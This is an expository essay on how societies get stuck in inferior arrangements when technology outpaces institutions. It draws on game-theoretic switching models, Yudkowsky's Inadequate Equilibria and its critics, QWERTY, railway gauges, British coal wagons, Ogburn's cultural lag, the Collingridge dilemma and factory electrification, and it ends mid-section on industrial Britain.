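# How Societies Get Stuck in Poor Arrangements When Technology Outpaces Institutions

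## What it means for a society to be stuck

A society is stuck when it keeps an arrangement that nearly all its members would exchange for a better one. They may agree on what is wrong, and even on the remedy, but still carry on for decades because whoever moves first loses by it or because the people with the power to change the arrangement profit from it. New technology creates more chances for this to happen, since a law that suited one set of machines stays in force after other machines have replaced them, until somebody revises it. Economists, sociologists and historians have studied such cases in railways, factory towns and the professions, and people now ask whether the same could happen with artificial intelligence.

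An *institution* is a lasting set of rules together with the bodies that make and enforce them. Driver licensing, for example, involves a traffic code, examiners who test drivers, and police who fine people for driving without a licence. An *equilibrium* is a state in which no one gains by changing their own behaviour while the others keep theirs, as when everybody in a country drives on the left. An equilibrium need not be good. An *inadequate equilibrium* is worse than another state the same people could reach, but no one can fix it alone. For example, a group of friends may all dislike the social network they use but stay because the others are there.

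*Path dependence* means that today's outcome depends on earlier events as well as present conditions. For example, a footpath may still bend around a tree that fell fifty years ago. *Lock-in* is a state that is very likely to persist because no one is both able and willing to change it. A rented building may keep a wasteful boiler because the tenants, who pay for the gas, cannot replace it, and the landlord, who can, does not pay for the gas. *Institutional lag* (the sociologist William Ogburn's older term was cultural lag) is the time institutions take to adjust after a technology changes conditions, such as the years when electric scooters fill the pavements before a city regulates them. An *incumbent* is a person or group whose income or power depends on the present arrangement, such as a taxi owner who paid a high price for a permit that has value only while the city limits the number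 of taxis.

### The switching game

Suppose two firms that deal with each other use an old paperwork rule. Each must decide whether to keep it or switch to a better one without knowing what the other will choose. Each gets 3 if both keep the old rule and 5 if both switch. If only one switches, it gets 0 because its partner cannot read the new forms, and the other still gets 3.

| | B keeps | B switches |
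|---|---|---|
| A keeps | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 3, B gets 0 |
| A switches | A gets 0, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If both firms use the old rule, a firm that switches alone lowers its payoff from 3 to 0, so neither switches and this is an equilibrium. If both use the new rule, a firm that goes back alone lowers its payoff from 5 to 3, so this is an equilibrium too. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium the firms will be in. That also depends on their history, which is path dependence in about its simplest form.

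Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will switch. Keeping the old rule yields 3 whatever B does. Switching yields 5 if B also switches and 0 otherwise, or 5*p* on average. Switching is therefore better for A only when 5*p* > 3, that is, when *p* is above 0.6. At even odds A expects only 2.5 from switching and keeps the old rule, even though A knows that both would be better off under the new one, and knows that B knows it. B is making the same calculation about A, and each firm's caution gives the other a good reason to be cautious. In a larger group, the equivalent of *p* = 0.6 is the *switching threshold*, the share of the others a person must expect to switch before switching is the better choice.

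A better new rule lowers the threshold but doesn't remove the trap. If switching together yielded 10 instead of 5, A would need a *p* of only about 0.3, but a firm that switched alone would still drop from 3 to 0, so both could keep the old rule indefinitely.

The switching game differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by cheating whatever the other does, so players who reached the good outcome would not stay there. In the switching game, the good outcome lasts once the players reach it, so one well-organised move is enough. But the game assumes that both firms gain. Suppose instead that B is an incumbent that makes its living from the old forms and would get only 2 under the new rule, while A would get 9. Their combined payoff would rise from 6 to 11, but B would refuse to switch even if it were certain that A would.

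### Where inadequacy comes from

The term "inadequate equilibrium" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published his short book *Inadequate Equilibria* in 2017. He did not think the underlying economics was new, but he sorted the causes, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words, into three categories.

Sometimes the people who make a decision gain nothing by deciding well. Yudkowsky's example is the Bank of Japan, which in his view kept money too tight for years at enormous cost. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander used made-up scores to illustrate what the central bankers had at stake, which was mostly their reputation. A banker gains 10 points from a boom under either policy. In a slump, he loses nothing if he kept money tight, because that was the respectable policy, but loses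 10 points if he loosened it. If tight money has a 50 per cent chance of bringing a boom, it is worth an average of 5 points to him, so he prefers loose money only if its chance is above 75 per cent. It is therefore in his interest to reject a policy with a 70 per cent chance of success for one with a 50 per cent chance.

In other cases, decision-makers might act if they knew about a problem, but the people who know cannot tell them in a way they have reason to trust. Some newborns cannot digest food and need nutrients, including fat, through a vein. For decades, American hospitals used soybean oil as the fat, and many babies who depended on it for a long time developed liver disease. A Boston hospital had a fish-oil formula that seemed to help. Yudkowsky explains the lack of outcry by comparing it to the used-car market, where a seller's assurance that a car is sound tells the buyer little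 because the seller of a bad car would say the same. Anyone can call a scandal urgent, and so many people do that a true alarm sounds like the rest. The Slate Star Codex review roughly estimates that, of perhaps ten thousand affected parents, a tenth might read up on the condition and a tenth of those might be able to tell the sound warning from quackery, which leaves a hundred people to persuade a federal agency.

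Yudkowsky most emphasizes systems that are broken in several places at once. He imagines a project that would do a great deal of good per dollar but bring neither the citations researchers want nor the prestige funders want. If funders cared only about the good done, one public-spirited researcher could get a grant and take on the project. If they want prestige, she finds no funder, and a public-spirited funder who turns up later finds no qualified researcher. Each needs the other, so this is roughly the switching game again, with a researcher and a funder in place of the two firms.

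### Hard to beat, easy to improve

Yudkowsky says that people who argue that poor arrangements cannot last confuse a market no one can beat with a society no one can improve. They reason that a $20 note would not lie on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week, because one of the thousands of people passing would pick it up. By the same reasoning, if hospitals were badly run, somebody would already have got rich by running a better one.

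He calls a market *inexploitable* if no one can profit from having a better estimate of value than the going price. The price can still be wrong. Suppose a town has 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 optimists who think that prices only rise, and 10,000 investors who expect a slump. If the houses were shares, the investors could borrow some, sell them and buy them back later at a lower price, and their selling would push the price down now. But nobody can do that with an individual house. So the optimists bid against one another and push the price too high, and the investors who can see this can't profit from it unless they already own a house to sell.

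A society is *adequate* in some respect if its members have already taken the cheap and obvious opportunities to produce something valuable. Yudkowsky judges adequacy at a specific price. For example, a medical system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if there is no known but unused way to do so.

A society can easily have one of these properties without the other. Academics compete hard for citations and funders compete hard for prestige, so a newcomer will find no easy way to get either. But there may still be plenty of cheap ways to save lives, because nobody's career depends on finding them. The Grand Central argument is sound for whatever people compete to get, but weak for anything else.

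### The danger of finding it everywhere

Yudkowsky warns that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism even slightly can argue that almost anything is inadequate, and that someone who sees inadequacy everywhere might as well be blind. He recommends asking what else would be true if an explanation were right. For example, if parents did not care very much about newborns, that could explain the infant-nutrition affair. But then we would not expect parents to drive for hours every month to fetch the fish-oil formula from Boston, as some did.

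His critics wanted a stronger safeguard. In the Slate Star Codex review, Alexander complains that Yudkowsky never properly addresses the "outside view", the habit of asking how often people in one's own position turn out to be right. In *Why Be Contrarian?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson, who once shared a blog with Yudkowsky, praised the book's account of broken institutions but denied that it supports the book's further claim that readers can often pick the right side when experts disagree. Someone may well do better than official advice by, say, putting his savings in an index fund, and still be no good at judging between two economists. This seems right, and it matters here because calling a whole society stuck usually means siding with some experts against others.

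The Bank of Japan is an awkward example in this way. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's real output had been falling, and that it grew by 2.3 per cent once the bank began to print money on a huge scale in 2013. He took this recovery as confirmation, but Matthew Barnett checked the official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) and did not find it. Output had not been falling, apart from the slump of the Great Recession, and he could see no clear change of trend after 2013. Hausman and Wieland (2015), who studied the policy while it was under way, found a weaker yen and higher share prices but muted effects outside the financial markets, with inflation still well below the bank's 2 per cent target. These findings do not prove the old policy right. Barnett does not say that the bank was wrong to print more, and the reasoning about bankers' reputations does not depend on this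 case.

### Slow, stuck and permanent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Omegaven, the fish-oil infant formula that is the book's central example, on 27 July 2018, eight months after the book came out. By then, one Texas hospital had treated nearly 300 babies with it over a decade, according to Texas Medical Center's *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies* (2018).

The case for the drug had also been less clear-cut than the book suggests. Guthrie and Burrin (2021), in *Impact of Parenteral Lipid Emulsion Components on Cholestatic Liver Disease in Neonates*, date the first study of fish oil as a treatment for the disease to 2006, and it covered two infants. Later studies mostly favoured fish oil, but many compared it with soybean oil at three times the dose, so the dose may explain some of the difference. In a blinded trial at equal doses, fish oil stopped the disease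 from getting worse but did not clear it up. No study showed that fish oil prevents the disease. The FDA (2018) acknowledged that the two studies it reviewed could not establish that Omegaven was better than soybean oil, or even as good, and approved it as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already had the disease. Twelve years is a terrible wait for the parents of a sick baby, but the rule did change after doctors ran studies and the agency reviewed them.

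An institution is *slow* if it will adjust late through its ordinary procedures, and *stuck* if it won't adjust until somebody changes the incentives or organises a joint move, or an outside shock breaks the arrangement. Hospitals' failure to prevent infections from central lines (tubes that doctors place in a large vein) looks more like being stuck. According to Yudkowsky, hospitals could cut these infections by half or more by enforcing a five-item checklist that included handwashing, but the practice failed to spread for many years. Infections eventually fell by 43 per cent nationwide. One probable reason was a law that changed hospitals' incentives by tying federal payments to their success in reducing infections.

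An arrangement is *permanent* if no help will ever change it, either because none will come or because none would work. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the arrangement is stuck. A single statute might still repeal a bad rule that has survived for a century. Permanence is also a slightly stronger claim than long-term lock-in, which is lock-in expected to last for a large part of civilisation's remaining life.

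People living under an arrangement cannot easily tell whether it is stuck or just slow to change. In 2016 an American doctor who wanted Omegaven for a baby had to apply for special permission, and the form would have been the same whether approval was two years off or never going to come. Asking who is working on the change, and what they would gain by finishing it, helps to tell the two apart. Doctors were already running trials of Omegaven, whereas nobody in the switching game is working on the change because each firm is waiting for the other.

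A lag can also turn into a stuck state if something becomes entrenched during the delay. Suppose a city takes eight years to write rules for holiday lets. In the first year, a few residents rent out spare rooms, and a strict rule would cost them little. By the eighth, investors have bought whole streets with mortgages that only nightly rents can cover, and they have organised to oppose the council.

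The same thing can happen with no opponents. If the old rule in the two-firm example is a stopgap, worth only 1 to each firm at first, switching is worthwhile once a firm thinks the chance of the other switching is above 0.2. After the firms have spent some years training staff and writing software around the stopgap, keeping it is worth 3 to each. That chance must now be above 0.6 before a firm will switch, even though the new rule would still be worth 5 to each.

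## How an inferior standard becomes hard to replace

In the two-firm example, the stopgap became harder to leave because each firm had built on it. A technique can also become harder to leave as more people use it, because it is easier to find a mechanic who can repair it, a teacher who knows it or a neighbour to share parts with. This is *increasing returns to adoption*, the tendency of a technique or rule to become more valuable to each user as more people use it. The economist Brian Arthur modelled competition between two such techniques in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and the version he published in 1989 became the standard account of lock-in.

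### Arthur's model

Arthur imagined people whose old machines wear out one after another. Each must immediately choose technique A or technique B and then keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they choose in random order. Nobody owns either technique, so nobody can sell it at a loss to attract early users. Each person compares the current returns from the two techniques, which depend on how many people have already chosen each.

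The economic historian Douglas Puffert, who surveyed the field in 2008, replaced Arthur's algebra with numbers. When neither technique has any users, a person gets a benefit of 10 from the one they prefer and 8 from the other. Each technique's benefit rises by 1 for every ten people who have adopted it.

| Previous adoptions of a technique | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to someone who prefers it | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
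| Payoff to someone who prefers the other | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

Suppose that A has *a* users and B has *b* users. Someone who prefers B gets 8 + *a*/10 from A and 10 + *b*/10 from B. The two are equal for her when A is 20 users ahead, and A is better once its lead is any larger. People who prefer A would choose it anyway, so from that point everyone chooses A and adds to its lead. If B gets more than 20 users ahead, the same thing happens in reverse.

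Until then, A's lead changes like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin, rising by one when a person who prefers A arrives and falling by one when a person who prefers B does. The lead eventually reaches one limit or the other, so one technique is certain to take the market, but nobody can say in advance which. The chances are even at the start, but if A gets ten ahead, its chance of winning rises to about three in four. Other techniques become less attractive with use. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. People then turn to whichever technique has fallen behind, and the market settles near an even split regardless of the order in which they arrive.

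A small subsidy to B may make it the standard early on, but the same subsidy has no effect later. When A is 60 ahead, someone who prefers B still loses 4 by choosing it, and the loss grows with every newcomer.

So far the outcome is arbitrary but not bad, because neither technique is better for everybody. To show that a market could settle on the worse technique, Arthur changed the payoffs so that everyone has the same tastes and B starts out worse than A but improves three times as fast.

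| Previous adoptions of a technique | Payoff if it is A | Payoff if it is B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 40 | 14 | 16 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 70 | 17 | 25 |
| 80 | 18 | 28 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first person compares 10 with 4 and takes A. That makes A slightly better and leaves B unchanged, so the next person takes A too, as does everyone after that. If each group of ten gets the payoff in its row, the first hundred people get a total of 1,450 from A, but they would have got 1,750 from B. The first thirty did better with A than they would have with B, but their choice hurts the people who come later. Once a hundred people have adopted A, it gives a newcomer 20 while B still gives 4, and more than fifty consecutive newcomers would have to choose B and accept less than 20 before it caught up.

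### Keyboards and railway tracks

Arthur assumed that people keep what they have chosen. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why real users stay with a standard, and took the typewriter keyboard as his example. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arranged the keys to stop his machine's typebars from jamming, and the gun maker Remington began selling the machine in the 1870s. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival machines had no typebars to jam, and some had a more sensible keyboard. But when touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, teachers used Remington's layout. Within about fifteen years, the main rival manufacturers were also offering QWERTY.

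David attributed QWERTY's persistence to three conditions. First, the parts of the system were interrelated, because a typewriter and a typist's training were of little use together unless they shared the same layout. Second, there were increasing returns, since every QWERTY machine an office bought gave students more reason to learn QWERTY. Third, some of the investment was hard to reverse. Manufacturers could rearrange a machine's keys cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

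The same conditions explain why more than half of the world's railway track has rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. According to Puffert, George Stephenson had worked with this gauge on a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle and used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. A rival team for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and most engineers have since thought Stephenson's gauge too narrow. The gauge has outlasted all of his equipment because wheels have to fit the track, and a railway almost never replaces both at once. It spread because a new line gains most by matching the lines it connects to.

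Few people now think widening the standard gauge would pay. More is wasted where different gauges meet. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in wide use, because many early builders had planned for local traffic and did not foresee a continental network. Companies there soon standardised once long-distance traffic grew, and the railways of the American South changed over together in 1886. Standardising was much harder where regional networks had grown large before anyone saw the value of a common gauge. Australia still has three gauges, and Spain has kept its own because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion. Puffert blames the mix of gauges more on poor foresight than on market failure, since the builders could not have known how traffic would develop.

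### Britain's coal wagons

Britain kept its small coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking these "silly little bobtailed carriages" in 1915. By then larger wagons were well known, and Germany and the United States were using them, so the builders' ignorance does not explain why Britain kept the small ones.

The collieries owned many of the wagons, while the railways owned the track and the engines. This arrangement had suited both sides in the mid-nineteenth century, and the government had written rules to stop the railways from cheating wagon owners. By the early twentieth century, the same rules meant that a railway had to either haul even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. Replacing wagons would also have saved a railway little until most of the old ones were gone, because yards and loading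 equipment had to handle every type still in use.

Economic historians disagree about how much the wagons cost the country. Va Nee Van Vleck argued in 1997 that they were a sensible choice, because small loads let coal users take deliveries as they needed them and larger wagons would have meant more carting by road. Peter Scott replied that few users benefited from small deliveries. He calculated that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent a year. They differ largely because Van Vleck took the wagons' ownership and the rules as fixed, while Scott estimated the gain from changing those too.

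Scott's question seems the better one here, because the rules made replacement unprofitable. Larger wagons came into use soon after the state nationalised both the railways and the collieries following the Second World War. But Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the rules earlier, so his 24 per cent does not quite measure what Britain wasted.

### The case against lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have spent much of their careers arguing that cases like this are rare or nonexistent in markets. They began with the keyboard. David had repeated a claim that the US Navy recouped within ten days the cost of retraining typists on a rival layout, which August Dvorak had patented in 1932. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Path Dependence* (1998) added that Dvorak himself, a lieutenant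 commander, had supervised the Navy study and that its design plainly favoured his keyboard.

A more careful test, described in the encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, found no advantage for Dvorak's layout. Earle Strong retrained a group of government typists on it, and they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then gave them further practice and compared them with an equally able group who practised on QWERTY. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent, though the design expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent. Puffert, who mostly sides with David, accepts that switching would cost more than it gained.

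Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but they offered no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was becoming the standard. David's explanation of why QWERTY won therefore still looks plausible, but the harm was much smaller than he supposed.

Liebowitz and Margolis's broader argument depends on a distinction between three "degrees" of path dependence, set out in full in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm, like parting one's hair on the left. In the second, people come to regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew when they made it. In the third, people get a worse outcome even though somebody knew of a better one and had a workable way to reach it. Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third as a market failure, and they say that nobody has demonstrated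 a case of it.

They think such a loss is unlikely because avoiding it is profitable. Suppose somebody owns technique B in the second of Arthur's tables. Making up B's shortfall of 6 for each of the first ten users and 3 for each of the next ten costs her about 90. B then matches A and surpasses it. She can charge up to 3 to each user in the fourth group of ten and 6 to each in the fifth, so she recovers her money by the fiftieth user. If A also has an owner who competes for users, B's owner can still outbid him, because B creates more value in total.

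This is a good argument, but it works much better early on. If a hundred people have already adopted A, the same owner has to match a payoff of 20 instead of 10, and her subsidies total about 510 before B catches up. She may still eventually profit if enough new users keep arriving, but she needs more than five times the capital and a lender who believes her forecast.

Liebowitz and Margolis also say that if people know the whole table and expect many users, they will all choose B even if no one owns it. That is possible, but as in the switching game, each person must also be confident that the others will choose B.

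The history of the video recorder supports them better. Sony's Betamax had a head start of about two years in the United States. In 1977 a VHS machine that could record for four hours went on sale, and it outsold Betamax within months. Buyers wanted to record films and football games, and a rival company made money by selling them a machine that could.

David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that path dependence has subtler policy implications than his critics presume. Puffert reports that David also thought the category of third-degree path dependence incoherent. Puffert himself replies that in most of the disputed cases people could not foresee the payoffs, so nobody could have prevented the loss. He thinks the question of remedies helps a government decide what to do but leaves out much of what is interesting. An outcome can be costly,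 last for generations and depend on one man's experience at a coal mine even if no one could have done better.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a cost. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of organising a joint move like the cost of steel, so they do not consider a standard inefficient if it is too expensive to leave. *QWERTY is efficient* (2016), a later theoretical paper, goes further with a model in which people choose between two networks at different times, and the worse one survives only when its survival is efficient. But unlike the cost of steel, the cost of a joint move depends on who owns what and which rules apply, as the coal wagons showed. By this reckoning, the coal wagons were probably an inadequate equilibrium, but QWERTY probably is not, because moving to the better state is not worth the cost.

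### Lock-in in the laboratory

It is hard to tell which product is better in a real market, but in a laboratory the experimenter decides. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran what they believed was the first experiment of this kind in 2009. According to a summary by Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), they put 80 people into groups of four, which played for 15 periods. In each period, everyone chose a platform to meet the others on. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five periods, and then a rival appeared.

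*Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014) reports an experiment in which four players chose between two platforms. The players were of two types, like buyers and sellers, and each did better with more of the other type on the same platform and fewer of their own. In one version, each player earned 9, net of the joining fee, if all four chose the better platform and 7 if all four chose the worse one. Anyone alone on a platform earned 1. Staying together on the worse platform was therefore an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would earn 1 instead of 7.

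Hossain and Morgan ran a game sixty times in which players chose between platforms, and their subjects "never got stuck on the inferior platform", according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). When the better platform came second and cost more to join, it took four periods to reach 90 per cent of the players. The post concluded that the theory that people get stuck on inferior standards should probably be abandoned, except perhaps for languages.

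Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 48 Norwegian students and got nearly the same result. For another 60 students, they changed only the reward for a player who was the only one of his type on the worse platform and was joined there by both members of the other type. They raised it from 13 to 24 before the joining fee. No equilibrium includes that situation, and meeting on the better platform was still an equilibrium, but in one version of the game the better platform's share fell below 30 per cent. The groups did not settle on the worse platform either. In the final set of games, 27 per cent of players changed platform from one period to the next, against 4 per cent with the original payoffs. A head start for the worse platform also made players 9 to 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one, although the effect was less certain with the original payoffs.

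Other experiments have produced the worse equilibrium itself. In *Adoption of a New Payment Method*, Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang (2017) had people choose between an old way of paying and a better new one. Players could settle on either, depending on the fee for accepting the new method and on the choices made on both sides of the transaction.

Hossain and Morgan's result is good evidence that a head start alone does not trap a small group whose members can all see the payoffs. But their players had nothing invested in the old platform and chose again every period, so a failed attempt to switch set them back only one round. The experiment therefore lacked David's third condition, investment that is hard to reverse. A railway that relays its track to a gauge its neighbours then reject loses far more than these players could.

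### From techniques to rules

Rules can have increasing returns too. Puffert cites Barry Eichengreen's history of the gold standard, in which each country gained by using the same monetary system as the others. In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), the economist Douglass North applied Arthur's reasoning to institutions in general. A legal system is expensive to set up, and people learn to work within it, create organisations and sign contracts that depend on it. North thought bad rules could outlast bad products because political bargains are hard to strike and enforce, and because people judge the results by ideas they formed under the old rules.

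The political scientist Paul Pierson extended this argument to politics in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). A customer who dislikes a product can buy another, but a citizen can't opt out of a tax code, and changing it takes many people acting together. People in power can use that power to rewrite the rules in their own favour. It is often hard to tell which policy caused which result, so voters learn slowly, and politicians seldom look far past the next election. Many constitutions are also designed to be hard to amend.

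Liebowitz and Margolis, the theory's most determined critics, concede much of this. Their cure for lock-in requires somebody who can own the better technique and collect the gain, but nobody can own a better inheritance law, and a despot's subjects cannot sign an enforceable contract to pay him to leave. They wrote in 1998 that inferior arrangements outside markets "might have considerable permanence". But this only means that one remedy is missing, and they also complained that North had relied on the same doubtful cases as everyone else. They cite work by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein on American states writing laws for a new type of company. The states' laws tended to become alike, but they did not particularly converge on the version that came first, although one would expect them to if an early lead were decisive.

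Governments, unlike markets, can also order everybody to switch on the same day. So North and Pierson give good reasons to expect a bad rule to outlast a bad product that has a well-funded rival, but they do not establish how often this happens. The coal wagons support both sides of the argument. Nationalising the industries removed an obstacle that the railways and collieries had failed for decades to bargain away, but the obstacle was largely a set of rules that the state had written and left in force.

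## Why institutions adapt more slowly than technology

The rules on coal wagons suited the railways of the 1850s but were still in force after the railways had outgrown them. The sociologist William Ogburn thought much of modern society's trouble followed this pattern. In *Social Change* (1922), he distinguished material culture, such as houses and machines, from the "adaptive culture" of laws, customs and beliefs through which people manage those things. He argued that adaptive culture usually changes later.

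One of Ogburn's examples was the American forest. Early settlers had more trees than they wanted, and some killed and burned them and planted crops between the stumps. Clearing land as fast as possible made sense while people were few and forests were vast. Ogburn judged that the country needed a serious conservation policy by about 1875, when industry and railways were growing quickly, but he found no large movement for one before 1904. He therefore put the lag at 25 years or more. He put the lag in American accident law at about half a century.

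Measuring such a lag requires a date for when the need for change arose and a date for when people responded, and the first is much harder to fix. Historians can look up when a conservation congress met, but no record shows when trees became scarce. Ogburn thought that some conservation would have been sensible early in the nineteenth century, which would make the lag nearly a hundred years. His figure of 25 years therefore depends partly on a judgement about when people ought to have acted.

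### Where the years go

Before a rule can stop a new machine from doing harm, the harm has to appear, and somebody has to notice it and identify the cause. Then people argue about the remedy, a legislature passes a law, and officials enforce it.

Biology often determines how soon a harm appears. Asbestos, for example, can cause a cancer that typically develops decades after a worker breathes in the fibres. Noticing the harm then depends on someone counting cases. A clerk with a register of deaths might see a pattern that a doctor treating one weaver with a cough would miss, but England and Wales had no civil register of deaths until 1837. Finding the cause takes longer when many things change at once, as when a growing factory town gets smoke, crowded houses, foul water and thousands of new arrivals in the same few years.

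How long people argue over a change depends largely on who would lose and who would gain. Ogburn pointed out that one class may need a change that only the whole society can make. A rule is also harder to give up if it is part of a wider habit of mind. Americans thought it was good business to make the most of whatever one owned, so they were slow to make an exception for forests. Sometimes there is no good remedy available. American cities had modelled their governments on those of small towns and states, and Ogburn blamed their long misgovernment partly on a lack of new ideas.

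Legislatures can pass laws only when they are in session, and most American state legislatures in Ogburn's day met every two years, often for short sessions. Enforcement depends on the number of officials and on how many people must change their habits. The managers of one subway asked passengers to enter by the end doors and leave by the centre ones, but gave up, in part because there were too many passengers to retrain.

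If the steps in an institution's response come one after another, the lag is their sum, which limits what a single reform can achieve. Suppose a harm takes 10 years to appear, 5 to be noticed and 10 to be traced to its cause. Debate over what to do then takes 15 years, legislation 2 and effective enforcement 8, for a total of 50 years. A new statistical office that cut the time to notice the harm from 5 years to 1 would still leave a lag of 46. In practice the steps overlap, and a government may act before anyone knows the cause, which can help or do harm.

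### Too early to know, too late to change

Waiting for evidence also gives the technology time to spread. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in 1980. While a technology is new, a government could change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

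*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the harms are easy to identify, but removing them is hard because other technologies have developed around the car and would have to change with it.

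The dilemma can arise even when a government makes no mistakes. Suppose a new fuel additive has a one in ten chance of causing £60 million of damage. Banning it in the first year would cost £10 million but prevent only £6 million of damage on average, so a sensible government allows it. Twenty years later, scientists establish that the additive is harmful, with nearly all the damage still to come. By then engines and refineries depend on it, and removing it would cost £100 million. Doing nothing is again sensible, although a ban in the first year would have left the country £50 million better off.

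Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He did not think better forecasting would help much. In the example, suppose manufacturers can build engines that also run without the additive for an extra £3 million at the start, so removing it later would cost only £20 million. If the additive proves harmful, the country then saves £40 million by removing it. A one-in-ten chance of saving £40 million is worth £4 million, so the extra £3 million is well spent.

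Croy objects that this remedy needs the foresight that Collingridge said nobody has. If the chance of harm is one in twenty, the flexible engines are worth only £2 million and the government should not pay for them, but in the first year it can't tell whether the chance is one in ten or one in twenty. Croy also denies that people are usually so ignorant. An electric car was a new technology in 1990, but after eighty years of petrol cars its effects were much easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908.

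This criticism is fair to the dilemma as a universal law but less damaging to the advice, because people can know something about a kind of decision without knowing much about the technology. Genus and Stirling stress this neglected part of Collingridge's work. For example, a few very large plants that rely on specialised and expensive equipment leave fewer choices open than many small ones, whatever effects the plants turn out to have on people nearby.

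Even after a government learns of a harm, it needs technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support to control it, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. The government may have to create any of these from nothing, which takes time.

### The long wait for the electric factory

Private firms can also take decades to adapt, even when they stand to profit. Thomas Edison opened his first public power stations in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990). They took about two more decades to reach half.

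In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts ran, and the walls had to be strong enough to support the shafts. At first, many owners added electric motors to this system, using each motor to turn a shorter shaft that drove a group of machines, which engineers called group drive. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change between 1880 and 1930.

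With unit drive, in which each machine had its own electric motor, a firm could arrange its machines in the order of the work, on one floor of a lighter building, and could alter one department without stopping the rest. But the change required a new layout and often a new factory. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay in adoption to old plants that still worked too well to be worth replacing. An owner who fully understood the benefits of a modern factory could still be right to keep the old one for another fifteen years.

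Changes outside the factory also helped electrification. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because power companies were by then largely free of regulation by individual towns and could build networks across whole regions. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade before. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

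Productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades before 1919 and by more than 5 per cent a year over the next ten years. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. David and Wright think that electric motors and more expensive labour together produced the surge.

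Official statistics can hide this kind of adjustment while it is happening. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 pumps a year. One year, the firm takes ten workers off production to redesign the plant and train the others, and output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10 per cent fall in productivity, because they don't count the better-organised plant as something the firm has made. The next year, all 100 workers are making pumps again, and output rises to 115. Statisticians record a 28 per cent rise in productivity, but they still don't count the redesign as an investment that helped to produce it.

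*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes how measured productivity first dips and then climbs when firms adopt a major new technology. It estimates that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official measure, after an adjustment for uncounted investment related to computer hardware and software. This figure reflects missing investment and does not measure how long firms took to adapt, but it suggests that a government relying on official statistics could see little happening in the years when firms were changing most.

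### Industrial Britain, 1780 to 1875

Britain industrialised first, so it had no earlier example to copy remedies from. On the estimates used in *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage (what a worker's pay will buy) rose by only 12 per cent. If wages had kept pace with output, the average worker in 1840 would have earned about 30 per cent more. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

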